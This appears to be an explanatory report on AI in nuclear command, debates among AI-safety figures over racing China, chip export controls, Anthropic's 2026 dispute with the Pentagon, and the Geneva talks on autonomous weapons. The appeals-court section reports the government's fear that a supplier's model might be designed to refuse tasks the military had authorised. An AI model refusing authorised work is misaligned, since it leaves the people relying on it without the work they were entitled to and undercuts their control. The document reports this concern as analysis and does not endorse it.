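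An existential-risk researcher might answer that abolition would be better but no nuclear-armed state is close to accepting it. By 10 October 2025, 74 states had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, none of them nuclear-armed. If a narrow rule lowers the chance of a war even slightly, the expected number of lives saved is large, and campaigners can still push for disarmament. The Biden–Xi statement is the best evidence for this approach, because two rivals that would not vote for the Assembly's broader resolution had already accepted the narrow version.

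A weakness of that evidence is that the United States and China gave up little by promising not to do something neither was known to want. The promise may still be useful if it makes a future government hesitate before building its own Dead Hand. But it does not show that the two governments would accept limits on software they value, such as AI that analyses warnings or tracks submarines.

The Assembly's resolution combined risk reduction with abolition, and the nuclear powers did not support it. A resolution on launch alone might win their votes, but some supporters of disarmament could see the omission of the weapons themselves as a concession. The two subjects still bring the groups together. In December 2026, speakers at the Nuclear Ban Forum, held before the first review conference of the ban treaty, warned that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. *Experts Warn Against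 AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that a Mexican diplomat spoke there about the risks of putting AI into nuclear weapons systems.

Funders have supported similar work. FLI's 2024 grant to the Federation of American Scientists covered nuclear deterrence, and in 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York gave $500,000 to a partnership between the Arms Control Association, the European Leadership Network and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment. Carnegie Corporation's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) says the partners will develop practical safety recommendations for AI and nuclear operations. The partners do not have to agree about abolition to do this risk-reduction work.

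### What a human in the loop leaves open

Suppose an AI system combines satellite, radar and intelligence reports, puts the chance of an incoming attack at 96%, and recommends one of three responses. A president with six minutes to decide and no way to examine the underlying data approves the recommendation.

This would satisfy the 2024 statement, because a human decided to use the weapons. It might also satisfy the British and French formula if officers had been involved in preparing the warning. Under the Assembly's text, the system would not have initiated the decision by itself, but it would be debatable whether anyone had exercised real oversight. Liao told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

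Keeping people at every step would help only if they could disagree with the machine. Petrov had a second source to consult and a reason to doubt the first. An officer who sees only a single score, from software that has already combined all the sources, has neither. Governments could require that at least one warning channel stay independent of the AI, that officers can see the original readings, and that the software show how often similar alarms have been wrong. None of the statements so far includes these requirements, and outsiders would find it very hard to check whether a nuclear power followed them.

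Taking missiles off high alert would address the shortage of time more directly. Since 1998 India has sponsored a yearly resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which calls for this step to guard against accidental use. If crews needed hours to prepare a launch, leaders would have time to question a warning, whether it came from a person or a machine. But a state that fears a surprise attack may want its missiles ready to launch at once, and it could give that up only if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

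## National-security hawks in AI safety and the case against arms races, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several people who fear an AI catastrophe have argued that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China instead of waiting for a treaty. They expect rivals to trust each other no more over AI than over nuclear weapons, where rivals seldom trust each other enough to take their missiles off alert. Others in the AI safety community, including FLI, see trying to stay ahead as the kind of arms race they have warned against since the 2015 open letter.

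### Aschenbrenner's healthy lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner has roots in the effective altruism movement, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI more capable than themselves. On 4 June 2024 he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he stood to gain if investors believed him.

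*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, contains his argument about China. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves so fast that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, soon follows. Billions of automated scientists could then produce a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

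Aschenbrenner doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors might find its submarines and millions of tiny autonomous drones might sabotage its nuclear forces before it could fire. The Gulf War does not support this claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A government planning such an attack would have to believe that almost every enemy warhead would fail, and it could never rehearse the attack in full.

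He also wants the lead for safety reasons. Developers might have to stop for six months at a critical moment to make sure they could control their systems. A country two years ahead could accept the delay, but one only two months ahead would probably keep going.

Aschenbrenner calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" and gives his best reason in a footnote. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. If both had eliminated their arsenals, the first to build a few weapons would have had an overwhelming advantage. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second case because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

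He would therefore postpone bargaining until the United States was clearly going to win. It would then offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

### Amodei's entente and his limits on weapons

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a similar sequence, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would first secure a lead in powerful AI, then bargain from that position by offering a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects it wanted the next one to focus on.

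Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay published on 26 January 2026 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). His greatest fear about misuse was a permanent dictatorship. He argued that present-day autocrats depend on people who sometimes refuse orders, but that a ruler with millions or billions of autonomous drones, coordinated by powerful AI, could defeat any army and have a drone follow every citizen. Kyle Bogosian, who otherwise defended autonomous weapons, had warned effective altruists in 2019 that such machines would not defect.

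Amodei worried most about the Chinese Communist Party and second about democracies with advanced AI, but he supported arming democracies "carefully and within limits". He considered mass propaganda and mass surveillance of a country's own population wholly illegitimate uses of AI. He found it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons, because they might help defend a democracy such as Ukraine or Taiwan. He asked for great caution, proper safeguards, and perhaps oversight by branches of government other than the executive.

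Amodei's main fear about these weapons was having too few "fingers on the button". Russell's argument about scale rests on the same worry, though Amodei was thinking of coups and repression as much as of massacres. Addressing Amodei's fear would require enough people to take part that some of them could refuse an illegal order, whereas the campaign's dignity argument requires at least one person to consider each victim.

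A large drone force could help a president seize power even if 20 loyal officers carefully approved every target. Requiring both the legislature and the courts to authorise a fully autonomous border defence would meet Amodei's concern fairly well, but the campaign would still object to the drones because they would select and kill people.

Amodei also wanted an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. He suggested treating some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity, which would expose individual leaders to prosecution. But he did not specify which uses, and he described himself as generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI. He made an exception for biological weapons, because even dictators do not want terrorists to have them.

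### Deterrence by sabotage

The third proposal came from Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposed deterring any state from trying to win the AI race outright. It called this arrangement mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutually assured destruction.

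Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a form of deterrence between states. If a state saw that a rival was close to building AI that would give the rival a decisive advantage, it would disable the project, at first through covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing the data centres. Knowing that the others would do this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believed sabotage was easy enough that this deterrence already existed between the leading AI powers. They also wanted states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups, and to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI. Military competition would therefore continue below the threshold that provoked sabotage.

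*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race because the threat slows both sides down. But it also warns that sabotage would probably only delay progress and could start a war, and that deterrence could become less stable as security improved. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, a rival's only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

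The threat also depends on good intelligence. Officials would have to distinguish a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one running commercial AI, possibly with little time, and a false alarm could lead them to bomb a country that had done nothing unusual. Stanislav Petrov could wait for ground radar to confirm or contradict the satellites, but AI training inside a building gives off no comparable signal.

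Aschenbrenner and Amodei argue that if rivals will build a dangerous technology anyway, safety depends on who builds it first and by what margin. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that rivals will try to build it and that a lead could be decisive, but they want to stop any state from gaining one. Their theory also implies a risk in Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once it knows it will lose, because that is when a state relying on sabotage would have the most reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognizes this risk and intends the offer partly to prevent such an attack.

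### When restraint is stable

A simple game shows what the disagreement depends on. Two states, A and B, can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The values below are invented, and higher is better. Each cell lists A's result first. L is the value of leading while the other state holds back.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, L |
| **A races** | L, 0 | 1, 1 |

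Suppose both states would rather share slow, safe progress than dominate, so L is 3. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by racing. The same is true for B, so once both are holding back, neither has a reason to stop. But if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore needs to know what B is doing. If p is the probability that B is holding back, A should hold back when

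4p > 3p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above one half. Inspections can make restraint stable by giving each state that much confidence in the other.

Now suppose B values a lead at 5. B does better by racing, whatever A does, and A's best response is to race as well. Both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Inspectors can't prevent this, because they would only confirm that B was racing. One such state is enough to ruin the arrangement, even if the other wants restraint.

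Aschenbrenner's point about breakout affects the value of falling behind, which might be −10 instead of 0 if it means conquest. With L back at 3, two states that both prefer restraint would then each have to be about 92% sure that the other would hold back before doing the same. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre of FLI had already accepted a reader's objection that states can want cooperation and still race out of fear.

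Sabotage makes a lead less valuable. If L is 5 and a rival has a one-in-four chance of disabling the leader's project, which would reduce its result to 1, the expected value of racing falls to 4, the same as restraint. If the chance is any higher, racing is the worse choice. This calculation leaves out the possibility that sabotage starts a war, which would lower the values for both sides.

Those who want a treaty are right if both states prefer mutual restraint to leading and can detect cheating before the cheater wins. If either condition fails, the hawks are right. The game also depends on the winner being able to control the superintelligence it builds. If nobody can control it, it is a disaster for both states, and neither gains by building it first.

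Nobody can directly observe these values in a government. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and based his case on its record of repression and on what it would be able to do. That record is a good reason to fear a Chinese victory, but it is weaker evidence that China would refuse a limit that also applied to the United States, since a repressive government may want to survive as much as any other.

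### The objection to seeking a margin

Disarmers reject the view that governments must accept the race. They argue that states create it by each seeking a safety margin, since two rivals cannot both be two years ahead. If American developers speed up to secure their margin, Chinese officials lose theirs and have a reason to speed up too. The signatories of the 2015 letter feared that one major power's work on autonomous weapons would provoke the same reaction.

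Aschenbrenner's account supports part of this objection. He expected visible American progress to "wake up" the Chinese leadership, which would then mobilise people, power stations and spies. A national project large enough to secure the lead would be hard to hide, so it could provoke the Chinese effort he wanted to outrun. He would answer that commercial success was going to alert China anyway. That is plausible, but a rival would draw different conclusions about a government's aims from its announcement that it must win than from a company selling software.

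The objection also concerns the weapons themselves. Aschenbrenner feared new biological weapons and mosquito-sized drones that could poison every member of an enemy nation. In his theory, the leading country would be able to make them first. His remedy therefore gives one state the means to make these weapons and relies on its restraint. Amodei's limits on democracies address this problem more directly than anything in Aschenbrenner's chapter on China.

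Both sides can cite nuclear history. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had used its lead in nuclear technology to build a system that limited the spread of the bomb in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. He called this the only proven path. But the American lead was greatest between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused a 1946 American offer to put atomic energy under international control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after five states had tested weapons, and the United States negotiated it with the Soviet Union. The American lead helped make civilian nuclear technology worth accepting, but the treaty needed Soviet cooperation.

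Max Tegmark, FLI's president, made the case against the hawks from within the AI safety community. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he warned that their strategy was gaining support among people working in national security, AI safety and technology. He wrote that Amodei and the research organisation RAND called it the "entente", while others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argued that the strategy was against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

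In a later post, Tegmark wrote that people who identified with the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps. Members of one, which he called "Race to superintelligence safely", typically believed that superintelligence was inevitable, so it was better for their own group to build it. The description fits Aschenbrenner and much of Amodei's writing, but it fits Hendrycks less well. He shared the hawks' interest in military strength and proposed threatening rivals' data centres, but his plan was to deter bids for superintelligence, while Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race for it.

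*Against racing to AGI* rejects the race without relying on goodwill, recommending both deterrence and specific forms of cooperation. Its case for deterrence is strongest if there is good evidence that a catastrophe, or an adversary's decisive advantage, is close. Positions can also shift, and by September 2026 Amodei was among those calling for slower frontier development, with global cooperation as one of the steps.

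Tegmark and other opponents of the race still have to say what the United States should do if it holds back and China does not, and the hawks have to explain how winning would lead to lasting security. Both questions are serious, and neither has a reassuring answer. A treaty would at least need inspections that detected violations early enough for a country to resume its own work. If China refused the deal that Aschenbrenner wants to offer, the United States would have to use force or watch its rival catch up.

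### Chip export controls

The most developed policy to come out of this debate restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. One of its sources was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes how the centre combined effective altruists' arguments about the importance of AGI with studies of the chip industry and China's dependence on foreign suppliers. The centre's research helped the United States compete in the AI race. Its funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which had also supported FLI, a leading opponent of the race.

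If China responds to export controls by building its own chip industry, the United States loses the leverage that comes from supplying China. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* explains why believers in AGI were willing to accept this loss. If the United States reached AGI first, and AGI then kept improving itself and every other technology, the lost leverage would hardly matter. But if AI advances more gradually, much of the reason for the controls disappears.

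Amodei thought that banning sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China was perhaps the most important single step. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the decisive period would very likely fall within those years. Aschenbrenner also praised export controls, but expected less of them. In 2024 he estimated that Chinese chips delivered a third to a half as much performance for the money as American ones. He thought electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

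A footnote in Aschenbrenner's chapter shows why expensive chips might not stop China. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, made up less than a fifth of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. So if manufacturing cost China three times as much, a data centre would cost at most about a quarter more. The calculation does not cover how many chips China could make, which Aschenbrenner called a critical open question. Amodei's argument depends much more on the number of chips than on their price.

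American policy has not followed either of them consistently. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts how the Trump administration first blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American restrictions, then allowed them after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Huang argued that the United States would be better off if China depended on American chips. Amodei likened such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings. The comparison is overdone, since a chip has many civilian uses, but he had a fair reply to Huang, which was that a country that depends on American chips can still use them to train military AI.

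People who oppose an AI race can still support export controls on advanced chips. These chips come from few factories and are easier to count than software, so a treaty on very large AI systems would probably rely on tracking them. The same controls can therefore support a treaty or a bid for dominance, and China's response may depend on which it believes the United States is pursuing. Export controls make it harder for China to win a race, but if Washington justifies them as a way to win, it also suggests that it values a lead more than restraint.

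Simmons-Edler and his co-authors had pointed out, however, that such controls hardly affect drone makers. The hawks' favourite measure therefore does little to restrict the weapons that humanitarian campaigners most want to prohibit.

### Defence contracts

The two sides also disagree over whether AI companies should work for the armed forces. Aschenbrenner wrote that American companies had a duty to do so, and that "we must build AI for American defense". Amodei said Anthropic supplied AI to defence and intelligence agencies in the United States and allied democracies because of the threat from autocracies. By early 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and a partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration agency track migrants.

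FLI's 2018 pledge relied on stigma, whereas Aschenbrenner made refusing to help sound like a failure of duty. A company can sell software for analysing intelligence reports without building an autonomous weapon, but it may find it hard to know what the customer does with the software once it is part of a military system.

Some critics saw the contract as proof that Amodei did not take his own warnings seriously. A writer in Current Affairs argued that he had explained the terrible power of these systems while working to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine". The writer also called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. That charge is somewhat unfair to the 2026 essay, in which Amodei warned that democratic governments might turn autonomous weapons on their own citizens and that their safeguards were already weakening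 in places. But his warnings make the criticism of the contract harder to dismiss, because a supplier that expects abuse needs a way to prevent it.

Anthropic's partnership with Palantir raises the issue in a milder form. Tracking migrants is an example of what the campaign calls digital dehumanisation, and it is close to the domestic surveillance that Amodei wanted to rule out. The partnership alone does not show that Anthropic's models were used to track migrants.

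Amodei's rule was that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". A company can write such a rule into a contract, refuse a particular use or withdraw its product. But the more a government believes it is in a race for survival, the less willing it will be to let a supplier set the limits. Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons within weeks of the essay.

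## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, 2026

Anthropic let the US military use Claude, its general-purpose AI model, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Trump administration insisted that Anthropic remove both limits. Anthropic, whose chief executive fears catastrophe from AI, refused to supply the kind of weapon that humanitarian campaigners want to ban, although its reasons differed from theirs.

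### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The terms had always prohibited the two disputed uses, but Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

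In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported. The department objected to a supplier having the final say. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If so, his complaint was fair, because a commander cannot wait for a company's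 permission during a battle. Amodei has maintained that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

"Lawful" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons. No treaty specifically prohibits them, and the Pentagon's 2012 directive does not clearly require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can also rewrite that directive, as it did in 2023. The clause would have left the Pentagon largely free to decide how much autonomy to allow.

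### The ultimatum and the sanctions

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

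At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, Michael was still exchanging draft contract language with Amodei and wrote that "we are very close here".

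In his announcement, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The dispute gives some support to the worry that opposing autonomous weapons would antagonise the US government, a worry Aguirre had dismissed in 2020. But officials soon resumed talks with Anthropic about Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, so the quarrel did not end the company's influence in Washington.

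OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In an internal memo that the press later published, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his description is weak evidence of what the safeguards could do. However, Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in such contracts, which suggests that OpenAI did not get the kind of veto Anthropic had wanted to keep.

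### Reliability and principle

The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why he refused to supply autonomous weapons. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and that Anthropic would "not knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". He added that such weapons could not be trusted to show a professional soldier's judgment without proper oversight, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today".

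Engineers and lawmakers could remove all of these objections. If a future model identified targets more accurately than trained soldiers in every test, and Congress set up strict oversight, Anthropic would have no stated reason left to refuse. But someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person would object just as strongly.

Amodei did not claim to hold that belief. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable, an offer the department had not accepted. Such research would be hard to reconcile with FLI's 2018 pledge not to support the development of these weapons. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, however well they work.

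Anthropic and the campaign agreed about what the Pentagon should not do with Claude in 2026 but disagreed about what it should eventually be able to do. The reliability argument has a practical advantage, because a developer knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and even generals who reject the ethical case for disarmament do not want weapons that might shoot their own troops. But opponents can answer the argument with better technology, a weakness that Rosert and Sauer also saw in the campaign's early emphasis on civilian casualties.

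Anthropic had a stronger case for its refusal on surveillance than for its refusal on weapons, because better AI would weaken only the objection to weapons. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable AI system might combine millions of these records into a portrait of every citizen, which no clerk could do, so the objection to surveillance gets stronger as AI improves.

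Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrow. It covered only systems that take humans "out of the loop entirely", and Amodei described the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine as vital to defending democracy. The limit allowed software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, which the campaign had taken up as an issue in 2025.

The war with Iran showed how much military use that line still allows. Amnesty International described an attack on a school in Minab as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. Nothing establishes that Claude was involved. His answer shows that the military can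 respect all of a supplier's limits without the supplier knowing whether its product contributed to deaths that humanitarian groups are investigating.

### Support for Anthropic

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were supporting a competitor against a customer their employers wanted. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups and technology trade associations also filed briefs in the first weeks, but no disarmament organisation did. The legal questions concerned free speech and government purchasing, and a ruling on them could not have prohibited any weapon.

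Foretek (2026) reported in October, in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, that Catholic theologians had argued that the company's position agreed with Church teaching. Lawyers for a think tank aligned with Trump used Anthropic's own statements about the threat that frontier AI poses to the world against it, according to Foretek (2026) in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. A developer that tells the public its technology is dangerous gives a hostile government statements to use against it, though the same warnings apply to its competitors' models.

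### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the sanctions before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a fair hearing. The statute in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

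The Washington appeals court ruled for the Pentagon in the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions". But Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the military considered necessary and authorised by contract.

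Lin had found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model on the military's systems. This does not fully answer the appeals court's worry, because Anthropic also trains the replacement, which might refuse more tasks than the old model. But the department tests each new model before using it and could reject one that refused too much. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, called the model "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. Such opacity is a reason for caution about any supplier's model, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other such models.

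The appeals ruling matters to any company that wants to limit how a government uses its AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority read the statute's phrase "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without acting secretly or maliciously. Anthropic argues that the law could now reach every government contractor. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness".

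Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

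Meanwhile, the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic as a supplier. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These limits are much wider than the two Lin described, and Michael did not explain the difference.

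The loss did not ruin Anthropic, though a smaller company might have given in. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, and the contract was worth only up to $200 million. Most of the danger came from the wider sanctions, which Anthropic told the court might lead other customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

### Contract terms as a restraint

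A contract can restrict a weapon much faster than a treaty can, because a company needs only one customer's agreement, not the consent of 128 governments. Anthropic's prohibition applied from the start of its military work, while years of talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule. A company can also name the exact uses it will not support and revise the list as its models change.

If Anthropic refuses a use, the Pentagon can go elsewhere, because Google, OpenAI and xAI also supplied models to its platform. If each of the four suppliers had an even chance of refusing and decided independently, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. The real chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. A supplier has more power when it offers something that others cannot, which may be why officials kept talking to Anthropic about Mythos.

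Anthropic also could not tell whether the military was keeping its promise. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. A future contract could let an independent inspector with a security clearance examine such records, which would make a breach easier to detect without giving the company a say in military operations.

Even strict terms of use for frontier models would not affect most autonomous weapons, because drones can run on small onboard computers with software from ordinary arms companies. Anthropic's refusal did not restrict these weapons or any that Russia or China might build.

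A treaty would bind the governments that joined it, whichever suppliers they used. If the United States joined a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic rejected would no longer cover them. Every AI company's contract would then exclude such weapons without the company having to negotiate for it. Congress could achieve the same result for the American armed forces by passing a law. Either route would need support from people in the same government that wanted Anthropic's limits removed.

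## The Geneva talks, 2014 to 2026, and what they suggest for a frontier AI treaty

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014 but have not begun to negotiate a treaty on them. In November 2026 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) postponed the decision again, until 2028. Some people who want international rules for frontier AI had hoped the talks would set a precedent, because autonomous weapons seemed an easier subject on which rival powers could learn to cooperate.

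### Five mandates, 2013 to 2026

Talks under the CCW depend on mandates, in which the parties agree on what a group may discuss, how many days it can meet and what its deadline is. France chaired the first informal meeting, which lasted four days in May 2014, and states met informally again in 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 the parties created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017.

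In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on human control. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia opposed it. The parties decide by consensus, so in November they only renewed the discussions, and they cut the meeting days from ten in 2018 to seven in 2019. In 2019 the experts completed eleven guiding principles, none of which prohibits anything.

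Supporters of a treaty failed again at the sixth review conference in December 2021, where Russia, India and the United States were among the objectors. They secured ten more days of talks in 2022.

The task has still changed over the years. The table paraphrases the main mandates.

| Agreed in | Task |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Discuss the questions that the new technology raises |
| 2016 | Explore options and try to agree on recommendations |
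| 2021 | Consider proposals and elaborate possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument, with its legal nature still open |

The parties took thirteen years to get from questions to an instrument, which in diplomacy can mean anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines.

### The General Assembly and the rolling text

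After 2021 supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, with 152 votes in favour. A second resolution received 166 votes in 2024 and a third 164 in 2025. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another, with 163 in favour. The committee's total isn't strictly comparable with the others, since some delegations miss either the committee vote or the vote in the full Assembly, but support has been large and steady for three years.

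These votes commit governments to little, because the Assembly can't order the parties to the CCW to negotiate. But it did arrange consultations in New York in May 2025, where the roughly one-third of UN members that have never joined the CCW could also take part.

In Geneva, meanwhile, the Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. It would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. By November 2025, 46 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it. That was little more than a third of the CCW's parties and far fewer than the 164 states that voted for the Assembly's resolution a few weeks later. Some of the others may just not have signed up yet, but endorsing a particular draft is a bigger commitment than voting for a general resolution.

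In September 2026 the experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument but left its legal nature undecided (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). People who wanted a treaty disagreed about the document's value. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign thought it could be the basis for a one-year negotiation. Løvold, in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), called it heavily watered down.

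The humanitarian groups and FLI lobbied together before the conference. That same month, FLI co-sponsored a forum in New York with the ICRC, the UN human rights office, six governments and The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen. Ministers and UN officials at the forum called for treaty negotiations to begin in November.

### The review conference

The seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

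Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. According to Infocom, a Greek news site, diplomats said its procedural objections forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get round its veto. Most of the bargaining therefore took place in private. The dispute also kept the conference from its ordinary business of reviewing how states were applying existing protocols.

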